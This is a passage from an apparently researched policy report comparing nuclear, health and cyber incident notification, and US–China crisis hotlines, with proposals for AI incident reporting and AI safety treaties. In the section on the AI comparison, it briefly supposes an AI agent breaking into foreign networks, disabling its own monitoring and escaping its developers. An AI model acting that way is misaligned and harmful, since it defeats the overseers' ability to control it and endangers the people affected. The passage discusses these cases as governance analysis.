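The convention had its largest test on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Japan could hardly have concealed the accident, because the whole world knew about the earthquake. The IAEA (2011) says that its on-call manager learned that day of possible damage at four nuclear plants. According to a later IAEA presentation, 230 of its staff then worked in shifts around the clock for 54 days. Japan reported the accident and the IAEA's system for relaying reports worked, but there were complaints about the content of the reports. Within days Yukiya Amano, the head of the agency, was asking Japan for faster and more detailed information, and he flew to Tokyo to press for it.

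A dispute in April shows how much the test leaves to interpretation. The plant's operator released 10,393 tons of contaminated water into the Pacific between 4 and 10 April, according to a Japanese government report cited in Maclean's *Fukushima Daiichi water only lightly contaminated*. South Korea and China complained that they had received no advance warning. Japan's government replied that it had told the IAEA and briefed foreign diplomats in Tokyo, and that the water would not immediately contaminate neighbouring countries (Kyodo News, *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world*, 2011). The convention allows a state to notify others through the IAEA, so Japan had a reasonable legal case, though its neighbours thought they were owed more information, and sooner.

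In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from processing used nuclear fuel. French and other scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied an accident, and no state has ever reported one. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so the duty to notify may not have applied. Monitoring from abroad can show that a release happened even when no government admits it.

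### The International Health Regulations

No instrument like the Stockholm air sampler can detect a disease outbreak from abroad, and outbreaks often go unrecognised for weeks even where they start. Until 2005 the international rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In November 2002 a new and deadly pneumonia, later named SARS, appeared in southern China. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, heard rumours of it before China sent an official report in February 2003. The virus soon reached more than two dozen countries.

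WHO's revised *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) took effect in 2007. They bind WHO members automatically unless a member objects in time. Each country has a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, but that office may need approval before it reports. Under the UK government's protocol, the British focal point needs the health department's approval to report even a confirmed case of a disease on the mandatory list.

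Annex 2 of the Regulations, the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, is a flowchart for deciding what to report. Countries must notify WHO of any case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For any other event that might be of international concern, including one with an unknown cause, officials ask four questions. If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify WHO. The table applies the questions to the 27 cases of pneumonia with no known cause that the city health commission in Wuhan, China, announced on 31 December 2019. The commission said that seven of the cases were severe and that many had links to a seafood market.

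| Annex 2 question | The Wuhan cluster on 31 December 2019 |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes. A quarter of the known patients were severely ill. |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes. Doctors could not identify the cause. |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Arguable. Wuhan is a transport hub, but the commission said it had found no clear evidence of spread between people. |
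| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably. SARS had led to both. |

The first two answers are enough, so China had to notify WHO even if it believed that the disease would not spread. This is an advantage over the nuclear convention, where the duty to report depends on a forecast of harm abroad. But the fourth question oddly makes the losses a government fears from reporting a reason it must report.

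A country has 24 hours to notify after it assesses the event, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. A Wuhan doctor had alerted local officials to unusual cases by 27 December. Whether China was late depends on whether one counts the 24 hours from her report, from the city's internal notices of 30 December or from a later judgement in Beijing.

Under Articles 9 and 10, WHO may act on unofficial reports, such as news stories and doctors' messages, without waiting for the government, and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO may share what it has with other governments. WHO learned of the Wuhan cluster this way, when its staff found the city commission's public statement online. It asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and received the first details on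 3 January.

### What the COVID-19 reviews found

The first message came quickly compared with SARS, but the information that followed was sparse. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January. The Associated Press later reported that government laboratories had decoded it more than a week earlier, and that WHO officials had privately complained about how little information China was giving them. China did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January.

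WHO's members commissioned an independent panel led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. It reported in May 2021 that the Regulations constrained quick action more than they helped it. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. It put only part of the blame on notification. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, which the panel thought it could have done eight days earlier, and many governments then did little throughout February. Better reporting from Wuhan would have given these governments more time, but it isn't clear that they would have used it. A separate committee that reviewed the Regulations criticized the text less and blamed countries for failing to carry it out.

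Governments negotiated amendments to the International Health Regulations from November 2022 to May 2024 and adopted them by consensus on 1 June 2024, according to the European Commission. A compilation by WHO (2023) shows that India, New Zealand and the United States wanted countries to assess an event within 48 hours of the focal point receiving the relevant information, and that Russia and Malaysia proposed a similar limit. The notification article, as reproduced by the Council of the European Union, does not include these limits and still counts 24 hours from the assessment. A separate annex sets a softer requirement, that countries should develop the ability to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

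The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a financial mechanism to help poorer countries build up their disease surveillance. According to WHO, they took effect on 19 September 2025, but only for countries that had not rejected them.

The United States started the process of amending the International Health Regulations by proposing a package of changes in January 2022. It rejected the result in July 2025, saying the amendments threatened American sovereignty. By its own account, it also left WHO on 22 January 2026. The Regulations have no clear rule for a member that leaves, so it is uncertain whether the 2005 version still binds the United States. A large outbreak there would probably still become public through American doctors, states and journalists, but if the Regulations no longer apply, other governments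 would lose the guaranteed contact and the standard form of report.

### Why governments under-report

A government that reports an outbreak or an accident may soon face travel restrictions or compensation claims. South Africa told WHO about a new coronavirus variant, Omicron, on 24 November 2021. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that the world was punishing it for its skill in detecting variants. After Chernobyl, West European governments estimated their losses, mainly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviet Union refused to discuss compensation and had little reason to volunteer details that could support a claim.

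Some simple arithmetic shows what can offset these costs. Let *L* be the loss from a report, *H* the value of the help it brings, *d* the chance that others will discover the event anyway and *P* the extra loss of trust if they catch the government hiding it. Reporting costs *L* − *H*, and silence costs *d*(*L* + *P*) on average. The government does better to report when

*L* − *H* < *d*(*L* + *P*)

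With invented values of 10 for *L*, 2 for *H* and 5 for *P*, a state loses 8 by reporting and an expected 15*d* by staying silent. Reporting is then better if *d*, the chance of discovery, is above 53 per cent. Dobrynin's remark about the Americans put *d* close to certainty. If *d* is only 10 per cent, the expected loss from silence is 1.5, and help would have to be worth more than 8.5 for reporting to be better.

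Treaties have done more to get accidents and outbreaks discovered than to secure help for the countries affected. WHO's right to use unofficial sources directly raises *d*, the chance of discovery. Help is harder to promise. The IAEA adopted a convention on emergency assistance alongside the one on notification, but it requires the country receiving help to return borrowed equipment where possible and to pay for any help that is not free. The new mechanism for health surveillance may do better if governments fund it.

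The sum leaves out two benefits of an early report. It could save foreigners, whom a decent government also cares about, and it may bring in expertise that makes the event less damaging. The sum also assumes that the government knows what has happened. The calm reports Ryzhkov received on Saturday and the delays in Wuhan suggest that local officials face the same temptation as national ones, since they expect blame from above. A duty between governments does nothing about this unless each country also requires the people who notice first to report, and protects them when they do.

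### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like a plant manager or a city health official, an AI company whose agent has broken into a foreign network has reasons not to report it. The company would lose customers and might face lawsuits, and its government might want to protect a leading domestic company. A reporting rule for AI incidents will have the same problem as Article 1 of the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident if it depends on the reporting side's own forecast of harm abroad. Contact points that are always staffed, and a first report sent before the full explanation is known, would be as useful for AI incidents as for radiation accidents.

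The comparison is weakest on detection. Radiation from Chernobyl drifted to Sweden, and the Swedes traced it to a short list of reactors in about three hours. An AI incident inside a company may leave no trace abroad. A foreign government has no instrument that would show that an agent in a laboratory had disabled its monitoring, or that a thief had copied a model's weights. An attack on a foreign hospital does leave evidence at the hospital, but the attacker can route the traffic through several countries. Hugging Face, for example, could not identify its attackers from the damage alone.

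AI reports are also more sensitive. The details that states report under the nuclear convention, such as wind direction and the height of the plume, are of little use to a rival. An explanation of how an agent escaped could reveal what the model can do or which weakness it exploited, which would make *L* larger between the United States and China than between most neighbours. Offers of help would also matter little, because neither government is likely to invite the other's engineers into its laboratories.

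The incentives favour silence about many AI incidents, because discovery is unlikely, reporting has serious consequences for whoever reports, and little help is on offer. Governments could make discovery more likely by requiring companies to report incidents, protecting employees who raise the alarm or giving outside evaluators access to the systems. These measures would play the role of Forsmark's gate monitors inside the companies, but they would inform the company's own government first, and other countries would still depend on that government to pass the warning on.

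## US–China crisis lines and cyber hotlines, 1998–2026

The United States and China have had a telephone line between their presidents since 1998 and another between their militaries since 2008, but Chinese officials did not answer in several crises.

### Three links

The idea of a leaders' line goes back to March 1971, when, as Miller found, a White House staff paper argued that China could easily accept one without attaching political conditions. In October 1997, President Bill Clinton announced a presidential hotline with China that would make it easier "to confer at a moment's notice", according to a transcript from the USC US-China Institute. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in 1998, during a visit to China that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates to 29 April–1 May.

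Clinton and his counterpart, Jiang Zemin, first used the line on 25 May 1998. They talked for 40 minutes about South Asia, where India had just tested nuclear weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* (1998). The call came 12 days after the last Indian test, so it was more a consultation than an emergency call.

In an interview, Mishra's *China* (2024), Tong Zhao, a security scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says that a message from Washington to the Chinese president first goes to a telecommunications office at the centre of the Communist Party, which forwards it. The same office reportedly takes messages on the defence line and decides which part of the military should see them. Little else about the procedure is public.

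The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministries signed in January 1998, set up meetings rather than a telephone line. Its text, the Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), provides for annual meetings of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each side. Working groups of specialists can study particular topics, and the two sides can agree to hold a special meeting about a specific concern. Discussions are confidential, apart from an agreed summary. Unlike the American–Soviet agreement of 1972, the text has no rules on how ships and aircraft must behave when they meet.

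The Defense Telephone Link took longer to arrange, after years of Chinese stalling, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Establishment of U.S.-China Military Hotline a Growing Possibility*. President George W. Bush raised it with Hu Jintao, Jiang's successor, in September 2007, and the Pentagon announced a formal agreement in February 2008 (Patterson, 2008, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, made the first call that April. He spoke briefly to General Liang Guanglie and congratulated him on becoming defence minister (*Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008).

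Defence ministers and other senior officials or officers can use the link. The detailed rules are in an annex of September 2015, the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015):

- The side that wants a call proposes it in writing, normally 48 hours ahead, and gives the reason and the names of the two people who would speak.
- In a crisis it can ask for a call without advance notice.
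- The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and the reply may be no.
- If the person requested is unavailable in a crisis, someone else may take the call.
- If the secure link is down, the two sides should consider an ordinary one.

Critics of the link often mention only the 48-hour requirement. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* applies it to every call, which makes the link sound slower than it is under its rules. The rules make an exception for crises, but it doesn't shorten the 24 hours allowed for a reply. The mechanism is also voluntary, so a defence minister can decline an urgent call in writing the next morning and still comply with the procedure.

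### Six tests

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said that it had misidentified the building. Clinton tried to call Jiang, but the two did not speak until a week after the bombing. Karson and Koh list this among the calls that went unanswered. Hotlines are supposed to help in cases like this, where Washington had an innocent explanation for something terrible. But many people in China did not believe the explanation, and a quicker call would probably not have persuaded them. Jiang also had to consider the angry crowds outside the American embassy in Beijing, and speaking to Clinton early could have made him look weak.

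On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan, an island in southern China, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane landed on the island without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, later complained that neither the foreign ministry nor the military had answered his inquiries for several hours, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S.-China Military Hotline a Model for Cross-Strait CBM*. Calls on the leaders' line also went unanswered. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said that in very difficult cases "it is sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone". The two governments settled the matter through ordinary diplomacy, with a letter in which Prueher said the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

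The defence link did not immediately change how the two militaries handled incidents at sea. In March 2009, when the link was less than a year old, five Chinese vessels shadowed an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, in the South China Sea. Military sources told The Washington Times (2020) that the American command in the Pacific called the US embassy in Beijing, which called the Chinese foreign ministry, which reached the Chinese military.

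The calls in late 2020 and early 2021 went better. American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack, amid tension over military exercises in the South China Sea and shortly before an American election. On 30 October 2020 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng, the head of China's Joint Staff Department, to say that the United States was not about to attack. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the Capitol. He assured Li that the United States was steady and that "democracy can be sloppy sometimes", according to the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa.

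When the calls became public in September 2021, Donald Trump and others accused Milley of going behind the president's back. Milley told the Senate that he had coordinated both calls with the defence secretary's office and that his job was to calm things down. The conversations may have been easier because the men already knew each other. The Washington Times had reported in August 2020 that Milley and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, were making it a priority to build rapport with senior Chinese officers. Li took the calls, but public evidence cannot show what China would have done without the reassurance.

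In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China fired missiles into the surrounding waters and cancelled calls between US and Chinese regional military commanders, the two countries' annual defence policy talks and their military maritime meetings. China did not formally suspend the defence link, but Karson and Koh say the cancellations made it useless in practice.

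Six months later a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The US government said it was spying, and China said it was a weather balloon blown off course. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei did not take the call, and China's defence ministry said that by shooting the balloon down the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. The diplomats were in touch sooner, and the American secretary of state met China's top foreign policy official in Munich two weeks after the shootdown.

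Chinese officials answered when the caller was offering reassurance or wanted to discuss a shared problem, as in 1998 and 2020, but refused or delayed when China had a grievance. This pattern rests on only half a dozen cases, and a refused call is more likely to make the news than one that went well. It still matters for any new line, because a country whose embassy or aircraft has just been hit usually has a grievance.

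### Why Beijing may not answer

Chinese officials argue that most dangerous encounters happen because American ships and aircraft come close to China's coast to watch it, and that the way to prevent accidents is for the United States to stop doing so. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, asked why foreign warships and fighters came so near to China at all, and advised other countries to "mind your own business". The United States replies that it operates in international waters and airspace, as the law of the sea allows.

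In the Chinese view, a reliable crisis line may lead to more close encounters, because American commanders have less reason to keep their distance if they know they can explain away a collision by telephone. According to some accounts, Chinese officials have compared such lines to seat belts that encourage drivers to speed. Economists would call this moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they are protected from the consequences.

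Kurt Campbell, who has held senior American posts on Asia, attributes this to a difference in how the two countries approach deterrence. In an article quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, he argued that the United States likes to deter by displaying its strength, while China prefers to create uncertainty. American officers may be more careful if they do not know how the Chinese military will react. By that reasoning, leaving a call unanswered could be useful to Beijing.

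There is little evidence for the moral-hazard argument, though it is coherent. The leaders' line was useless in the crisis over the 2001 collision, yet the United States resumed its surveillance flights within about five weeks, so the lack of a reliable line did not keep American aircraft away for long. The risk also falls on both sides, and the only person who died in the collision was a Chinese pilot.

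Campbell warned in 2005 that the Chinese military suspends exchanges to signal displeasure or to retaliate. The Congressional Research Service describes repeated cycles in which China breaks off contacts, then gains leverage by deciding when to resume them. According to Zhao, China also suspended a hotline with Taiwan, set up in 2015, after Taiwan elected a president less friendly to unification. Suspending a line gives a government leverage when it loses little by doing so and the other side badly wants the line restored.

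Some of the silence may have more ordinary causes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese defence minister does not command any forces. The Party's Central Military Commission commands them, and the minister mainly deals with foreigners. A minister who answered the phone in a crisis might know less than the American caller, and could say little until his superiors had agreed on a position. American officials have sometimes tried to reach a vice-chairman of the commission instead, but China does not regard a vice-chairman as the defence secretary's counterpart.

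Zhao says China usually prefers private two-way contact when it is seriously worried about escalation, and he does not think it rejects crisis communication in general. He says the obstacle is a disagreement about which military behaviour is risky. He suggests that the governments first agree on broad principles, which would give officials in Beijing a reason to work on the details. One such principle is that AI should not be allowed to make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

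### What worries American officers

A hotline that usually works might be more dangerous than one that never does, because the United States could come to depend on it. James Fanell, a former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, told The Washington Times that China might encourage this dependence and then not answer in a crisis. American commanders could then spend the first minutes of an attack trying to call China when they should be moving ships.

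Others worry that even if someone answers, the call could be deceptive. A Chinese officer could offer reassurance to buy time for an attack, or someone could use voice-imitating software to impersonate an officer. Michael O'Hanlon, whose warning about deception applies to any hotline, thinks calls work best between people who have some respect for each other, even grudging respect.

These are good reasons not to delay action while waiting for an answer. A commander can request a call and prepare forces at the same time, as President Johnson did with the Sixth Fleet in 1967. The two sides could also use codes to confirm who is speaking, though not whether that person is telling the truth. If the Americans treat the line as an extra source of information and limit how long they wait for an answer, they lose little when nobody picks up. They would find it harder to avoid relying on the line,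 because that habit would grow in quiet years when calls went through.

### Why the maritime talks lasted better

The maritime talks have also been interrupted, but the two sides have returned to them. The talks did not prevent the 2001 collision, which happened less than a year after Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, called the agreement a successful confidence-building measure. In September 2001, the two sides held a special meeting on Guam to discuss how to avoid another collision. After the break over Pelosi's visit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, and the maritime talks resumed in early April 2024, according to the Department of Defense (2024). The two militaries met twice more in 2025, in Shanghai and Hawaii.

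One reason is that the talks never require an instant answer. Chinese officers arrive with instructions that their superiors have had weeks to approve. A meeting cancelled in August can still be useful if it is held the following spring, but a call about a collision is of little use if it comes a week late.

China also values the talks because its officers can complain about American surveillance off their coast, and the American side has to listen. On an emergency call, Chinese officers would mostly be answering American questions. The confidentiality rule lets officers discuss a pilot's mistake without a public argument, and the leaders do not need to be seen talking.

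Regular use probably helps as well. Miller cites press reports that a line between American and Russian air commanders in Syria carried up to ten or twelve calls a day while relations between the two governments were poor. Both air forces were flying over the same country, so refusing to talk would have endangered each side's own pilots. The American and Chinese navies meet less often, but they also have practical business to discuss. The talks let them review how crews have followed the agreed rules for encounters at sea, in place since 2014.

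The maritime talks have lasted partly because their aims are more modest. They are held annually, which is too infrequent to stop a crisis as it unfolds. Civilian satellites are a more encouraging example of fast communication. Zhao says an American space operations centre can warn its Chinese counterparts of an imminent collision directly, without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. The subject is technical, neither country wants the debris, and a warning does not imply wrongdoing.

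Zhao also mentions proposals for direct lines between regional commands, such as the Chinese command responsible for the South China Sea and the American one for the Indo-Pacific. The two commanders held their first call, by video, in September 2024. It was arranged in advance, so it did not show whether they could reach each other at short notice.

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communications and on preventing crises between their forces. The one-page Chinese statement about it had few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to stabilize relations beyond the two leaders' friendship.

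A promise to sign a memorandum adds little to the 2015 annex, which already explains how to ask for a call. A new text could help more by shortening the 24-hour reply time in a crisis, or by naming duty officers who may speak before their leaders have settled on a position. Both changes would be hard for Beijing, because officials there would have to give up some control over who speaks and when.

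### The 2013 cyber package between Washington and Moscow

Cyberattacks gave governments a new reason to build crisis lines. In June 2013 the United States and Russia announced a three-part set of links. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* presented them as an extension of traditional confidence-building measures, and Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013) describes each part.

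| Link | Who communicates | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Computer emergency teams | Technical staff | Sharing details of malware and other threats |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Duty officers, for their governments | Formal questions about serious cyber incidents |
| Direct voice line | Senior officials at the White House and the Kremlin | Managing a crisis that a cyber incident has caused |

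Under this design, more urgent problems go to more senior people. An engineer who finds strange code on a network can send it to another engineer, while two senior officials can talk if a power station goes down. The emergency teams matter most early on, because they may be able to stop an attack before anyone knows who is behind it. The risk reduction centres already had the equipment and staff from their nuclear work. A new working group was supposed to meet regularly to discuss threats, but the United States suspended it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea.

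The best-known use of the package came during the 2016 American election campaign. Hackers stole e-mails from the Democratic Party and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and websites including WikiLeaks published them. President Barack Obama raised the hacking with Vladimir Putin in person in September, and on 7 October the American government publicly blamed Russia. On 31 October, a week before the election, it used the risk reduction centres to warn Moscow against further interference and to say that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace.

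American officials said they saw no cyberattack on the voting itself, and some thought the warnings had helped. They may be right, but nobody outside the Russian government knows whether it had planned such an attack. WikiLeaks kept publishing the stolen e-mails until the election, even after the message. Russia denied responsibility. Its foreign ministry later said the two sides had corresponded through the centres from October 2016 to January 2017, and that Washington had refused to let it publish the exchange.

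The message did at least reach the right people officially, so Moscow could not claim to have misunderstood a newspaper report. Washington used the channel to issue a threat rather than to clear up confusion, because it believed it knew who had done the hacking.

Direct talks achieved more when the hackers were criminals. In 2021, gangs extorted money from American companies by locking their computers. American officials believed the gangs were operating from Russia, and President Biden pressed Putin to act. The two governments set up expert talks, and in January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had arrested members of a gang called REvil at the Americans' request, a step much easier to verify than a promise. The cooperation ended soon afterwards, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

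### The 2015 US–China commitment and its hotline

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and passing them to competitors. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its own companies an advantage. This political commitment was narrow because it did not cover ordinary spying, which the United States also did to China and had no intention of stopping.

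The two leaders also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime. At its first meeting, the American attorney general and secretary of homeland security met with China's minister of public security, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). The officials agreed to set up a hotline that people up to the rank of minister could use, according to Chen (2015), in *Consensus reached on cybercrime*. The hotline would connect law enforcement and security departments, and would normally handle requests for help with investigations.

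The line took another year to build. In June 2016 the two sides agreed on its scope, purpose and procedures and promised to test it before September, according to The World and Japan Database's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016). They had held a tabletop exercise in April, in which officials talk through an imaginary incident. The line was operating by December, and the two sides planned to review its use routinely, according to the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). The same document lists plans to exchange malware samples and the addresses of hostile computers, and to tell each other whether the information had been useful.

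In 2017, the Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a new one, which met once and endorsed the hotline again. There is no well-documented case of the hotline helping to settle a major incident.

The evidence about the commitment itself is mixed. FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply. The fall had begun in 2014, more than a year before the agreement, around the time the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising the military and cracking down on corruption then, which may have stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

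The commitment may have helped for a while and then failed as relations got worse. American officials could have raised their suspicions on the hotline, but it gave them no right to inspect anything in China, so they had to judge compliance from what American companies found on their own networks.

### The UN's list of contacts

Most pairs of countries have no cyber hotline, so a United Nations working group developed a global directory of points of contact. The directory opened in May 2024, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs runs it. Each participating state can list a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. If a small country finds that an attack on its banks is coming through computers in a distant country, its officials can look up whom to call.

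More than 100 states had joined the directory by 2025. The UN office sends them test messages twice a year to check whether the contacts reply. Officials change jobs and phone numbers, and a directory full of outdated contacts would be worse than none because people would waste time trying them. A successful test shows that someone reads the messages, but not that this person can reach a minister at night or has permission to say anything useful.

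Participation in the directory is voluntary, and a state can ignore another state's request. In July 2025 the working group concluded its work and agreed that a permanent UN body would succeed it and continue the directory. The directory demands little of states and includes countries that would never negotiate a bilateral line. Because participants may have no established relationship, it can do little more than introduce them, and a message sent through it lacks the authority of one sent over a channel that two presidents have agreed to use.

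### When the sender may be the suspect

Radar can usually show where a missile came from, but tracing a cyberattack takes longer, and the attacker can plant false clues. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, an attack disrupted the organisers' network and website. Parts of the malware resembled the work of North Korean hackers, but researchers found signs that someone had forged the resemblance. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. If South Korea had called Pyongyang that night, a truthful North Korean denial would have sounded like a lie.

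In addition, private companies often hold the evidence. The Democratic Party hired a security company, CrowdStrike, to investigate the 2016 intrusion. James Comey, then FBI director, told Congress that the bureau never had direct access to the party's servers and relied on what the company provided. A duty officer at a risk reduction centre can forward a question within minutes, but the answer may depend on a company that has to consider its clients' wish to avoid publicity and wait for its lawyers to review the material.

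An accused government's denial is worth very little by itself. Suppose that officials in the victim's country think there is an even chance that the other government ordered an attack. With invented figures, say that an innocent government always denies it and a guilty one does so 95 per cent of the time. After a denial, the chance that the government is guilty is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49 per cent

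The call has barely changed anything. Now suppose that the accused government shuts down the attacking computers within an hour, which an innocent government would manage 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one would be willing to do only 10 per cent of the time. The chance of guilt falls to

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.60) ≈ 14 per cent

A cyber hotline is therefore more useful for asking the other government to do something than for asking whether it is responsible. The request has to be specific, which creates a problem Johnson did not face when he told Moscow about the *Liberty*. To get a server shut down, the victim has to identify it. This tells the other government's police where to look if that government is innocent, but if it is guilty, its hackers learn which of their machines the victim has found and can move to the others.

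## How proposed AI safety treaties are built, 2023–2026

Governments would use a crisis line to report an AI agent that is already out of control. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would act earlier, by banning the training of the most dangerous models or allowing it only under supervision. No government wrote any of the drafts discussed here, but they show what negotiators would have to settle: which models the rules cover, what their developers must do, who can change the rules, why a country would join and how it could leave.

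The drafts have different aims. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban all models above a fixed size. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would keep development legal but have an international body check that each country regulates it properly. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general convention with protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the earlier drafts and adds its own Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which large projects could continue only while auditors found the risk acceptable. It also covers the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), by Tolga Bilge, and a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI.

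The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a variant with a different governing body.

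### Which models the rules cover

Most of the draft treaties sort models by training compute. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and large amounts require specialised chips that only a few companies make. More training compute also tends to produce a more capable model, a pattern known as a scaling law.

| Draft | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
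| Miotti | 10²¹ and 10²⁴ | Regulation above 10²¹, a ban above 10²⁴ | An agency that the parties would still have to negotiate |
| Bilge's TAISC | 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Only a joint laboratory may develop models above 10²³; a ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | An international commission |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | National regulation that meets international standards | An organisation that certifies countries |
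| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Safety evaluations before development continues | An international AI safety agency |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | None; four levels of risk | Nothing at the lowest level, then a licence, then a joint laboratory only, then a ban | Five bodies, including a political council |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold | Audits of the model, its security and the developer's management | A network of national AI safety institutes that can pause development |
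| Scher and colleagues | 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance approval above 10²², a ban above 10²⁴ | A US–China council with a technical body |

Scholefield and colleagues list Miotti's threshold as 10²¹, but in the treaty text this is only where regulation begins.

Scher and colleagues would let people own up to sixteen H100s, a widely used type of Nvidia AI chip, without supervision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴. The limit exempts hobbyists and makes it impractical to secretly carry out a training run large enough to be banned.

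Most of these limits are lower than the ones governments have chosen. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules above 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and a California bill that the governor vetoed would have used the same threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that seventeen of the twenty define which general-purpose models their rules cover, but only the European Union and South Korea also set a numerical threshold. Under such a treaty, officials in most of the others would be administering a new kind of rule.

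By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above Scher and colleagues' 10²⁴ limit. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

The way a treaty counts operations can matter as much as the cap it sets. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do much training with shorter, less precise numbers. A company that trained with 8-bit operations could argue that four of them equal one of the treaty's, and so perform four times as many under the cap. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

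They set a separate limit of 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Without it, a company could take an old model and keep improving it. The limit applies to each run, so a company might still try several runs just below it. Inspectors would probably notice, since every run above 10²² needs their approval.

### What developers and governments must do

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first disclose its training code and data. Both an American and a Chinese inspector must then approve the run in writing at the site. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The variant published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more lenient, as a developer that hears nothing for 30 days may go ahead unless the agency extends the deadline.

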